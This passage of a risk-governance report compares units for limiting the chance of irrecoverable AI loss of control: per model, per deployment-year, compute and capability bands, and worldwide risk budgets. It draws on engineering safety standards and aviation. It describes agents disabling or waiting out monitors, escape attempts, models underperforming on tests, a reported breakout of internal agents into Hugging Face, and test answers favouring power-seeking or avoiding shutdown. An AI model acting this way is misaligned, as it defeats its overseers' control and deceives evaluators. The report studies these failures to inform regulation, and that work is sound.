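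If a developer doubles its release pace, the total risk allowed each year doubles under a per-model limit but stays the same under a limit per deployment-year. The second limit therefore seems better at controlling total risk, which it does by holding each model to a stricter standard. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per deployment-year, a model that serves for six months may carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 over its life, and one that serves for three months may carry only 1 in 40,000. If the danger comes mostly from making a new model, a developer that doubles its pace has to make every model twice as safe. A regulator might want that pressure, but the developer would need evidence that each model was safer, and a plan to retire it sooner would not provide that.

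These totals are the risk the limits allow. The actual risk could be lower in every case, or higher if developers' estimates are wrong. Setting a worldwide total first and then dividing it up is a separate question.

### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Engineers who design safety equipment face a similar choice. Their general standard for electronic and software-based safety systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains how the standard works.

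Some safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, may not act for years. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that such a system has no influence on the equipment until it is needed. If a function is needed less than once a year on average, engineers measure it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

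Other functions work all the time or nearly so, as in much railway signalling. Engineers measure the dangerous failures per hour of such a function, because it makes little sense to ask how often it fails when called on. They also use the hourly figure for functions called on once a year or more.

The standard has four levels of strictness, each ten times stricter than the one below. At the strictest level, a rarely used function must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and a continuous one must have fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Over a year, the hourly limit amounts to about a 1 in 11,400 chance of dangerous failure. The two limits are therefore nearly equal for a function that gets one demand a year.

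The link between them is a multiplication:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a shutdown system fails once in 200 demands and a dangerous situation arises once a year, an accident will happen every 200 years on average. If the situation arises every two years, an accident will happen every 400 years on average.

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, mostly resembles the continuous kind of function, because it acts throughout its service and the danger comes from those actions. Lundteigen distinguishes the control system, which makes the equipment do its normal job, from the safety system, which steps in when the control system malfunctions. The agent belongs with the control system, so its natural measure is a rate over time, which favours deployment-years.

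The safeguards around an agent are more like the emergency valve. A monitor that halts an agent when it tries to copy itself elsewhere has to work at the moment of the attempt, so it should be measured by its probability of failure on demand. Suppose a model's copies make one serious attempt to escape control every two years on average, and the tolerable frequency is 1 in 40,000 per year. The safeguards may then fail in at most 1 in 20,000 attempts, which falls within the strictest level of IEC 61508. Some industries exclude that level because they think it unrealistic to build and run such reliable equipment, according to Lundteigen, although many railway signalling functions reach it.

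How often a developer tests a safeguard affects whether it can achieve such a figure. A monitor may break without anyone noticing until the next test. If it breaks once in ten years on average and the developer tests it yearly, each failure lasts about half a year, so the monitor is broken about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, it is broken about 0.4% of the time, which is still far above 1 in 20,000.

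The multiplication also assumes that dangerous situations arise independently of whether the safeguards are working. This holds for a pressure tank, where a broken relief valve does not itself cause the pressure to rise. But a capable agent that was trying to escape might wait until the monitor was down, or disable it first, and the chance of failure on demand would then be much higher than tests had indicated.

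Neither measure covers every kind of failure, even for ordinary equipment. Lundteigen distinguishes failures caused by hardware wearing out from systematic faults, which are mistakes in design, software or procedures and are hard to quantify. A software fault can stay hidden for a long time until particular conditions trigger it. The standard deals with systematic faults mostly by requiring careful methods, such as certified programming tools and, at the higher levels, systematic checks of error-prone code.

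A tendency in an AI model to evade control would be a systematic fault, and the usual methods for handling such faults do not fit. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. Lundteigen says this is because training data specify an AI system only implicitly, nobody can review its code in the usual way, and its behaviour is hard to understand and predict. The IEC and the standards body ISO published a technical report in 2024 on possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and work towards a formal standard is under way.

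Systematic faults help explain why each unit is partly right. Training either creates a fault or does not, so that risk is per model. A faulty model causes a disaster only if it meets the conditions that trigger the fault, and the chance of that grows with time in service. If the conditions are common, nearly every faulty model will meet them within weeks, so retiring it after six months achieves little and a per-model limit fits the risk better. If the conditions are rare, the risk depends heavily on time in service, and a limit per deployment-year fits better.

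### Copies of one model

A developer runs a popular model as many copies at once, each handling different work. Neither a per-model limit nor a limit per deployment-year accounts for the number of copies. Dividing the model's risk by that number would wrongly treat the copies as separate machines, like aircraft.

Copies of a model are not separate in that way, because they all have the same weights. Any fault that training leaves in one copy is in all of them. Two aircraft of one type also share a design, but many faults are specific to one aircraft, such as a worn part or a maintenance mistake.

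A simple calculation shows the difference. Let q be the chance that a model's weights contain a fault that could cause an irrecoverable loss of control. Let s be the chance that a single copy of a faulty model meets the triggering conditions in a year, and let n be the number of copies. The chance that the model causes a loss within a year is

q × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the n copies sets off the fault, and the formula assumes that they do so independently. With q at 1 in 10,000 and s at 1 in 1,000, both chosen only for illustration, the results are:

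| Copies in service for a year | Chance that the model causes a loss | The same chance divided by the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | about 1 in 105,000 | about 1 in 10.5 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 16 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a billion |

As more copies run, the risk per copy falls to a figure that sounds like an aviation standard, while the risk to the world rises a thousandfold and then levels off. Beyond 10,000 copies, a developer could halve its risk per copy just by running twice as many.

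Treating the copies as independent can also overstate the risk. If a developer applied the 1 in 10 million for a single copy separately to each of 10,000 copies, it would get about 1 in 1,000 for the model. That is ten times the true figure, which cannot be higher than the chance that the fault exists.

Neither unit accounts for the number of copies, which is a real weakness. In the middle of the table, going from 100 copies to 1,000 raises the risk more than sixfold, but a limit per model or per deployment-year stays the same. The formula may even understate the effect of adding copies, since copies that can communicate might together do what one could not. Counting compute would at least reflect the growth in copies.

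Shared faults matter for safeguards too, because a developer may use one copy of a model to check another. When a single cause disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and IEC (2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of such failures on hardware. Suppose a checker misses 1% of dangerous actions. Two checkers that fail independently would both miss 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause they share, both miss about 1 in 900. If all their failures come from shared causes, both miss 1 in 100 and the second checker adds nothing. Two copies of one model probably fall between the first and last cases, because they have the same weights but may have different instructions and see different information.

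Variants that customers train from a shared original also inherit many of its faults. If 50 variants each had an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the total would be 50 in 10,000. The actual chance of a loss could be much smaller, because one inherited fault might account for most of the risk in all 50. Adding the allowances would then count that fault 50 times. A single allowance for the original and everything derived from it would avoid this repeated counting. But it would also make the original developer answerable for variants it did not train and, if the weights are public, cannot count.

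## Could compute or capability level serve as the unit?

Running ten times as many copies of a model takes about ten times as much computing power, so a limit per unit of compute would account for growth in the number of copies, which limits per model and per deployment-year do not. Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points.

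### What to count

Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the number the finished model uses to answer questions and carry out tasks, and it grows for as long as people use the model. Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of capping AI development, gives example caps of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running the AI. A system running at the second cap would use as many operations in 116 days as the largest permitted training run.

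The essay excludes discarded trial versions from the final model's total. That makes sense for a cap on what one model can do, because discarded versions do not make the final one more capable. But a measure of exposure would be incomplete without them, since a trial version could escape control before anyone discarded it.

Three other units count a model's work more directly. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. A query is one request to a model. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour, which makes it the closest match to aviation's flight-hour. The table shows how four changes would each affect these counts if nothing else changed.

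| Unit | Ten times as many copies | Tasks twice as long | Half as many operations per token | Agents do the same work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Inference compute | × 10 | × 2 | × ½ | Same |
| Tokens | × 10 | × 2 | Same | Same |
| Queries | × 10 | Same | Same | Same |
| Agent-hours | × 10 | × 2 | Same | × ½ |

Queries are the crudest of the four units that vary with use, because a request for a recipe and an instruction that keeps an agent busy for a week each count as one query. Agent-hours fall when agents take the same number of actions in less time. Tokens come closest to counting what models do, but a token from a small translation program counts the same as one from an agent that controls a data centre.

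### The case for compute

Outsiders could check a compute figure more easily than most other facts about a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. It also warns that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit. Compute leaves less room for that because it requires physical chips, which researchers can track. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A reliable count would measure only exposure, and the developer would still have to estimate how much risk each unit of compute carries.

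Compute also tracks the amount of AI activity. According to the same newsletter, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A count of models would not show that growth.

### From a small test to billions of queries

Queries have a practical advantage as a unit, because a developer can test a model on a sample of them before release. But a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. A behaviour that appears once in a million queries will almost certainly be absent from the test and will appear on the first day of service.

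In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to predict rare behaviours from a small test. One answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. If the model refuses a harmful query 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies with it once, the query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

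They then studied how the worst queries get worse as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. For large n, they found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extremes such as floods.

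To illustrate the forecast, suppose the worst 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in the test would therefore have reason to expect some after deployment.

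Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The Gumbel-tail method, which fits only the worst test queries, underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits one curve to all the test queries did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

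They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries, which they call aggregate risk. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the formula is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The arithmetic is the same as for many copies of a faulty model, but without assuming that every copy has the same chance of failing. From tests of 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

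In another experiment, closer to loss of control, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used 100,000 versions of the standing instructions that tell the model what job it is doing. Their forecasts of how many versions would make the model choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

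A regulator could use such forecasts to estimate how often a model would make a dangerous attempt. A model that receives a billion queries a day and tries to escape control in one query per trillion would make about 0.37 attempts a year. If the safeguards failed in 1 attempt in 20,000, the chance of an escape would be about 1 in 55,000 per year, and some fraction of escapes would be irrecoverable.

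The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but a year of service at a billion queries a day is more than 100 million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at larger scales, but say that checking this would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model, and users put new models to new uses.

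### What changes inside a unit of compute

An operation is a less stable unit than a reactor-year because better methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, a gain in what researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If methods improved threefold a year, a developer two years from now could use 10^25 operations to make a model that would take 9 × 10^25 today. At that rate, an estimate of the risk per operation would be out of date within months.

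Bogaart and colleagues note that inference performance can also improve much more than raw speed in operations per second, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure these gains. Two data centres with the same rated speed could therefore support very different numbers of agents.

A fixed allowance per operation would also reward waste, because a developer that used ten times as many operations to make the same model would get ten times the allowance.

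A fixed limit per operation also allows the total risk to grow as fast as compute. Suppose the limit allows a total worldwide risk of 1 in 100,000 this year. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the permitted total would be 39 times higher after four years, or about 1 in 2,600 per year. If it grew fivefold a year, the total would be 625 times higher, or 1 in 160. The regulator would have to cut the limit per operation every year to keep the total constant. A limit per reactor-year has the same weakness, but the total grows more slowly because countries take decades to build reactor fleets.

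### Compute as a first filter

For such reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to define acceptable risk, and using capability tests for most later decisions. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but one that is easy to measure and to forecast early in development. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and imposes stricter duties on its provider. A model above that threshold may still be safe enough to release.

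Mistakes do less harm in a filter than in a limit. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, but the same mistake in a limit keeps a useful model off the market. A filter still needs updating, because a dangerous model that falls below the line may get no special scrutiny. If compute requirements fell at the invented rate of threefold a year, a model that needed exactly 10^25 operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years, and the filter would miss it.

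### Effective Compute-at-Risk

One way to keep compute as the base is to weight it by what a model is able to affect. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the idea from Basel III, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. He proposes a score for the AI systems that developers use internally:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

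C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 (cannot act on its own) to 1 (the most autonomous system observed so far). R is its reach, from 0 to 1, which is the share of users and other systems it could affect if it went wrong, measured against the most widely deployed model. A high score would lead to stricter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. Two companion scores measure how much expert testing a model has had and how consistently it behaves under pressure.

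The main difficulty is that multiplying training compute by autonomy and reach can give very different systems the same score. A frontier agent in a sealed test environment, with 10^27 operations of training compute, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.001, scores 9 × 10^23. A customer-service chatbot with 10^25 operations, an autonomy of 0.1 and a reach of 0.9 gets the same score.

Mehta anticipates this problem and would set a small minimum for R for any model above a certain capability, then recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. With a minimum of 0.05, the agent would score 50 times as high as the chatbot, and with a minimum of 0.01, ten times as high. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the minimum someone chooses.

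In July 2026, the blogger thezvi described an actual case of this kind in *AI #178*. Models OpenAI was using internally had repeatedly broken out of their sealed environments, and one swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the break-in, the formula would have given those agents a reach near zero, apart from the minimum. Recalculating would have been too late, because the agents extended their own reach and the score would have risen only after someone noticed.

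For loss of control, the relevant reach is what the model could affect if its containment failed, multiplied by the chance of that failure. But that chance is a large part of what a loss-of-control frequency is meant to measure, so using it as an input would make the formula partly circular.

Scaling to the frontier causes another problem. If a new system is twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the previous leader's autonomy value drops from 1 to 0.5 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for deciding which systems need the most precautions at a given time, but it would not suit a limit that had to mean the same thing every year. The score also measures how much damage a misaligned model could do, without estimating how often that would happen.

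### Capability is a condition

Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself, but capability cannot serve as the denominator of a tolerable frequency.

An exposure unit has to be additive, as reactor-years are. Capability scores are not additive, because two models that each score 150 on a capability index do not have a combined capability of 300. Exposure also accumulates with time or use, whereas a model that scores 150 today will still score about 150 after five years of service if nobody improves it.

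Dividing risk by a capability score also gives a meaningless number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, any "risk per point" would fall, even though the models would be just as dangerous.

Capability instead affects how high the frequency is. Road safety works in a similar way: crashes per mile depend on speed, so an analyst might compare the crash rate at 30 miles an hour with the rate at 70, but would not calculate crashes per mile an hour. For AI, the frequency per deployment-year is a function of capability, λ(c). When the risks are small, the total for a year is approximately the sum, over all models, of

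λ(c) × deployment-years

Agent-hours or tokens could replace deployment-years, with λ changed to match. The NRC already applies its ceiling on core damage frequency only to light-water reactors.

### The averaging error

Leaving out the condition can hide nearly all the risk. Imagine ten nearly harmless models, each with a 1-in-a-billion chance per year of causing an irrecoverable loss of control, and one dangerous model with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The average across the eleven is about 9 in 100,000. A regulator who applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 per deployment-year to that average would find it satisfied, even though the chance that one of the eleven causes a loss within the year is about 1 in 1,000.

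Developers could lower the average risk per model by releasing more harmless models. With 99 of them and the same dangerous one, the average would fall to 1 in 100,000, but the total risk would still be about 1 in 1,000. Applying the limit to each model or limiting the total would catch the dangerous one.

The same mistake can happen within a single unit of use. Most tokens and operations go to ordinary work, so a developer's average risk per token could look tiny even if most of the risk came from a few agents with access to its training systems.

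The average of 9 in 100,000 is the right figure for someone who picks one of the eleven models at random, knowing that one is dangerous but not which. A developer with a new, untested model may be in the same position. Capability tests would replace the average with a figure close to either 1 in a billion or 1 in 1,000, and the developer could then decide differently depending on the result.

### A separate limit for each band

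A regulator could sort models into bands by capability and give each band its own frequency limit. There is little published work on how to do this. Koessler and colleagues describe a related method, in which a company decides how much risk is tolerable and models how a system could cause harm. The company then works out the capabilities at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Developers have published similar capability thresholds, but without tying them to a frequency.

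The figures in this table are invented to show how bands would work.

| What models in the band can do | Models in service all year | Limit per deployment-year | Total allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and do short tasks | 300 | 1 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |
| Work alone for a day | 30 | 1 in 10 million | 3 in a million |
| Do most of the work of AI research | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

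The limits add up to about 1 in 30,000 per year, and the three most capable models account for 90% of that. The most dangerous models get the loosest limit. Irrecoverable loss of control is equally bad whichever model causes it, so the regulator has no reason to base the limits on how bad the harm would be. A question-answering model might meet a limit of 1 in a billion with no extra precautions, so there is no point in giving it a looser one. If all 333 models had the same limit of 1 in 100,000, the total allowed would be about 1 in 300, a hundred times higher.

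### If danger doubles every five points

Using a capability index in this way requires an estimate of how quickly risk rises with the score. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, assumes that the danger doubles with every five points on the Epoch index (ECI). ptd takes the five-point figure from Epoch AI's documentation of the index. Five points used to correspond to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that AI systems can complete, judged by how long a person would need.

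ptd calls the assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and uses it to decide when developers should be spending 25% of their compute on safety. By ptd's figures, the worst nuclear disaster cost about $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. Getting from one sum to the other takes about seven or eight doublings. At five points each, that leads to a score between 203 and 208.

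This reasoning concerns the size of the damage. Applying it to frequency also requires assuming that a model five points higher is twice as likely to cause an irrecoverable loss of control. Nobody has evidence for that figure, and the relationship may not be smooth. The risk might stay near zero until models can defeat their safeguards, then rise sharply.

The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points can still illustrate what a fixed limit would demand. The best scores have lately risen by about 15 points a year, which would mean an eightfold increase in danger each year. If safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 dangerous attempts today, they would have to stop all but 1 in 8,000 after one year and all but 1 in 64,000 after two. The two-year figure would go beyond the minimum for the strictest level of IEC 61508 (1 failure in 10,000 demands). If activity also grew 2.5-fold a year, keeping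 the total steady would take a 20-fold improvement every year.

Progress may now be faster than 15 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a November 2026 METR report on AI development at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The next table applies those multiples to 15 points a year and includes a slower relationship between score and danger for comparison.

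| Pace of progress | Points per year | Safeguards must improve by, if danger doubles every 5 points | Safeguards must improve by, if danger doubles every 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | 15 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 19.5 | 15 times | 3.9 times |
| Twice as fast | 30 | 64 times | 8 times |
| Three times as fast | 45 | 512 times | 23 times |

The METR estimate is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate also covers only one developer's progress on well-specified tests.

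Mehta's proposal would require stricter precautions when the leading developers' combined Effective Compute-at-Risk rose quickly over weeks to a few quarters. A test result that crossed a preset threshold could tighten the requirements immediately. This would help safeguards keep up with progress, but it would not show that they had cut the risk by the factor the table requires.

### How reliable is the score?

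An index made for comparing models may be a poor way to assign them to bands. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's task lengths and on ECI scores greatly overstate the length of real-world tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks with a clear right answer. If he is right, danger may rise more slowly than scores. That inference is weaker for hacking, because whether a system got in is as clear in a real attack as on a benchmark.

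The index itself also changes. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that Epoch AI adopted to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new version's results depend on how perfect scores are handled. A perfect score shows only that a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, so statisticians often replace it with a figure slightly below 100%, and the choice of figure affects the result. If danger doubles every five points, an upward revision of two points would raise a model's estimated danger by about a third. A regulator that wrote index points into a rule would also need to specify the version of the index.

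Models can also deliberately perform below their ability. Mehta cites research in which frontier models did so on tests they recognised. A developer that trusted such a result would assign the model too low a band and too low a frequency.

The developer can account for that doubt by weighting each band's frequency by the probability that the model belongs in that band. Suppose models in the table's top two bands just meet their limits, and a new model has a 90% chance of belonging in the middle band and a 10% chance of belonging in the top one. Its estimated frequency is then about 1 in 900,000 per deployment-year, eleven times the middle band's limit.

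## How would a limit for the whole world be divided?

For irrecoverable loss of control, there is a good case for a regulator to set a total limit per world-year first and then divide it among individual models. The alternative is to set a limit for each model and accept whatever total results.

A family that lives beside one reactor is in no more danger when the country builds another 500 miles away, so a limit per plant protects that family even if the fleet grows. Irrecoverable loss of control would affect everyone, so each model adds to every person's risk. If 20 models each carry a risk of 1 in a million per year, each person on Earth faces a risk of about 20 in a million per year. The risk to the world as a whole is the same, so the same limit would protect both one person and the world.

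Irrecoverable loss of control can happen only once, so the relevant measure is the chance that it happens at all. Each year, that chance is close to the sum of the risks from all models. The sum remains meaningful when developers rename models, replace them faster or run more copies.

A risk budget is a total amount of risk shared among several sources. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes one for a single developer, which may take on risk up to its tolerance and divides that amount among capabilities. For example, a developer that focuses on coding might allot a larger share to cyberattacks. But each developer would have its own budget, with no limit on their combined risk. No published proposal appears to divide one worldwide limit among developers, and the best precedent for the arithmetic comes from aviation.

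### How aviation reached 1 in a billion

The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour is one share of a larger total. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aircraft safety, traces the limit back to a rate of about four accidents per million flight-hours. Aircraft systems, such as the flight controls, caused roughly 10% of these, or four per 10 million hours. The objective for systems was stricter, at less than one per 10 million. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions, meaning different system failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective by 100 gives 1 in a billion for each.

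Both the 10% and the 100 are rough assumptions. An aircraft with 400 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have four accidents per 10 million hours, which is the rate the objective was supposed to improve on.

Some failures get no share of the budget under this scheme. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, exempts emergency exits and similar equipment because evacuations vary too much to determine a probability. The agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment. An AI regulator could do the same for a route to loss of control whose probability nobody can estimate, such as a model gradually manipulating its overseers. The budget would then no longer cover the whole risk, so it would be a mistake to give that route's share to the others.

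Aviation also sets its limit per flight-hour, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, the permitted number of accidents doubles. Regulators can tolerate that because they can still correct other aircraft after a crash, but a budget for irrecoverable loss of control has to cover all activity combined.

### Five developers, four models, five routes

Suppose the world limit is 1 in a million per year, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. Five developers each keep four models in service all year, and each model could cause an irrecoverable loss of control by five routes. It might copy itself to outside computers, sabotage the training of its successor, seize critical infrastructure or manipulate its overseers, or thieves might steal it and remove its safeguards. With equal shares at every step, the allowances are:

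| Level | How many | Allowance for each, per year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Developer | 5 | 1 in 5 million |
| Model | 20 | 1 in 20 million |
| Route | 100 | 1 in 100 million |

The allowance for one AI route is almost 900 times as strict as the aviation limit for one failure condition, about 1 in 114,000 per year of continuous flight. If a model made one serious attempt a year by that route, its safeguards could fail in at most 1 in 100 million attempts. Two independent safeguards that each failed once in 10,000 attempts, the threshold of the strictest level in IEC 61508, would just meet that limit.

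If each route has a fixed share of the limit, a model can be rejected even though it is safe enough overall. Suppose one route has a risk of 2 in 100 million and the other four have 0.2 in 100 million each. The total is 2.8 in 100 million, within the model's allowance of 5, but the first route exceeds its share of 1. The FAA removed the same defect from its launch rules in 2016, when it merged the limits for debris, toxic gas and blast into one. The single limit is also slightly looser than the three added together. A developer could likewise set one limit for all its routes, and perhaps for all its models, provided it estimated the risks by comparable methods.

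### A newcomer and a rule-breaker

If a sixth developer arrives with four models and the same allowance as the others, the world total rises to 1.2 in a million. To keep the total at 1 in a million, the regulator must cut every developer's share to 1 in 6 million and every model's to 1 in 24 million. A model that only just met the old limit would then fail the new one without having changed. The regulator could avoid this by reserving part of the total for newcomers, or by requiring them to obtain a share from an existing developer.

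A fifth model from an existing developer is easier to handle. If the limit applies to the developer as a whole, the new model has to fit within the same 1 in 5 million, and no other developer's share changes.

The other developers can compensate for a rule-breaker only up to a point. If one of five developers takes twice its share of the risk, the other four can keep the world within its limit by cutting their risks by a quarter. If it takes more than five times its share, the world exceeds its limit even if the other four shut down.

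### Routes that share a cause

The division assumes that the risks can be added, but a sum can count the same fault several times, as it can with variants of one original model. If a single hidden fault opened all five routes and carried a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, adding the routes would give five times the model's true risk. All 20 models could also share a flaw if their developers used similar training methods. As long as each individual estimate is right, shared causes make the sum too high, never too low.

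Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a similar approximation to split a single AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. They call the split operational and do not claim that the parts are causally independent, so the analyst's ratings determine where any risk from interactions is counted.

Shared causes of failure matter more in the estimate for a single route. If 1% of the failures of each of the two safeguards that fail once in 10,000 attempts come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million attempts instead of once in 100 million. With one attempt a year, a single route in a single model would then use up the entire world limit.

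Aviation regulators have dealt with unnoticed failures for decades. An earlier version of the FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), advised designers to assume further failures on the same flight unless the combination was extremely improbable. But the rules still allowed aircraft in which an unnoticed failure could combine with a second one and cause a disaster. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA final rule, linked some past accidents and incidents partly to weak standards for unnoticed failures. It requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The FAA also noted that aircraft systems are much more integrated than when it established its criteria in 1970. An AI monitor that has silently stopped working closely resembles an unnoticed failure in an aircraft.

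### Who gets what share?

Giving every company an equal share is simple, but it rewards companies for splitting up, because two subsidiaries would receive two shares. It also gives a maker of small translation programs as large a share as a maker of the most capable agents, which would probably leave much of the total unused while the agent maker struggled to comply.

Dividing the limit in proportion to capability would give larger allowances to developers whose models pose more risk. It would also reward developers for building more dangerous models, because a higher score on a dangerous-capability test would bring a larger share. Under capability thresholds, developers benefit from low scores instead.

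Shares in proportion to compute would be easier for outsiders to check. Based on the Epoch AI newsletter's figures for where the world's AI compute has gone, American developers would get a limit of 7.2 in 10 million per year and Chinese developers 1 in 10 million. China seems unlikely to agree to that. A regulator could weight the compute by autonomy and reach, as Mehta does to decide who needs stricter precautions. He defends such rough weights by arguing that the risk weights in banking rules are also estimates and have still proved useful.

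Tradable shares would let a developer that can reduce its risk cheaply sell its spare allowance to one that cannot. The nearest proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), is about making AI systems more efficient, not preventing catastrophe. It would cap the computing used to serve consumers each year and issue tradable "AI Allowances", but leave training uncapped because a cap on all computing could damage research. A risk budget would have to cover training, since loss of control could begin there.

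The same paper distinguishes capped schemes from credit schemes, which set a baseline for each company but no total limit. Under credit schemes, pollution can keep rising as an economy grows. A limit per model resembles a credit scheme, because each new model brings a new allowance.

Trading risk allowances doesn't shift harm toward people near the buyer, as trading permits for many pollutants can, because everyone is exposed to every model. But a developer can only estimate its risk, whereas a factory can meter its emissions. Suppose a developer with a share of 2 in 10 million estimates its risk at 0.5 in 10 million and sells the other 1.5. If its true risk is 2 in 10 million and everyone else uses their full allowance, the world total is 15% over the limit, even though every developer appears to comply.

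Open-weight models probably need their own reserve, because each one uses part of the total every year for as long as people run it. If the regulator reserved 2 in 10 million per year and each open-weight model added a risk of 2 in 100 million per year, ten releases would fill the reserve. An eleventh would need allowance from elsewhere, or evidence that one of the older models no longer added any risk.

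### Counting only what a model adds

Developers often assess marginal risk instead, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines in use: what people can do unaided, the AI available at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. They consider marginal risk sensible in general, partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Experimenters can compare people who have a model with people who do not, but they cannot estimate the absolute risk of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also regards safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model adds risk beyond that of existing tools.

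The competitor baseline is the most contentious. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to it, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy at that time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm the rival's position rigorously, announce any such change, and remain more protective than the rival.

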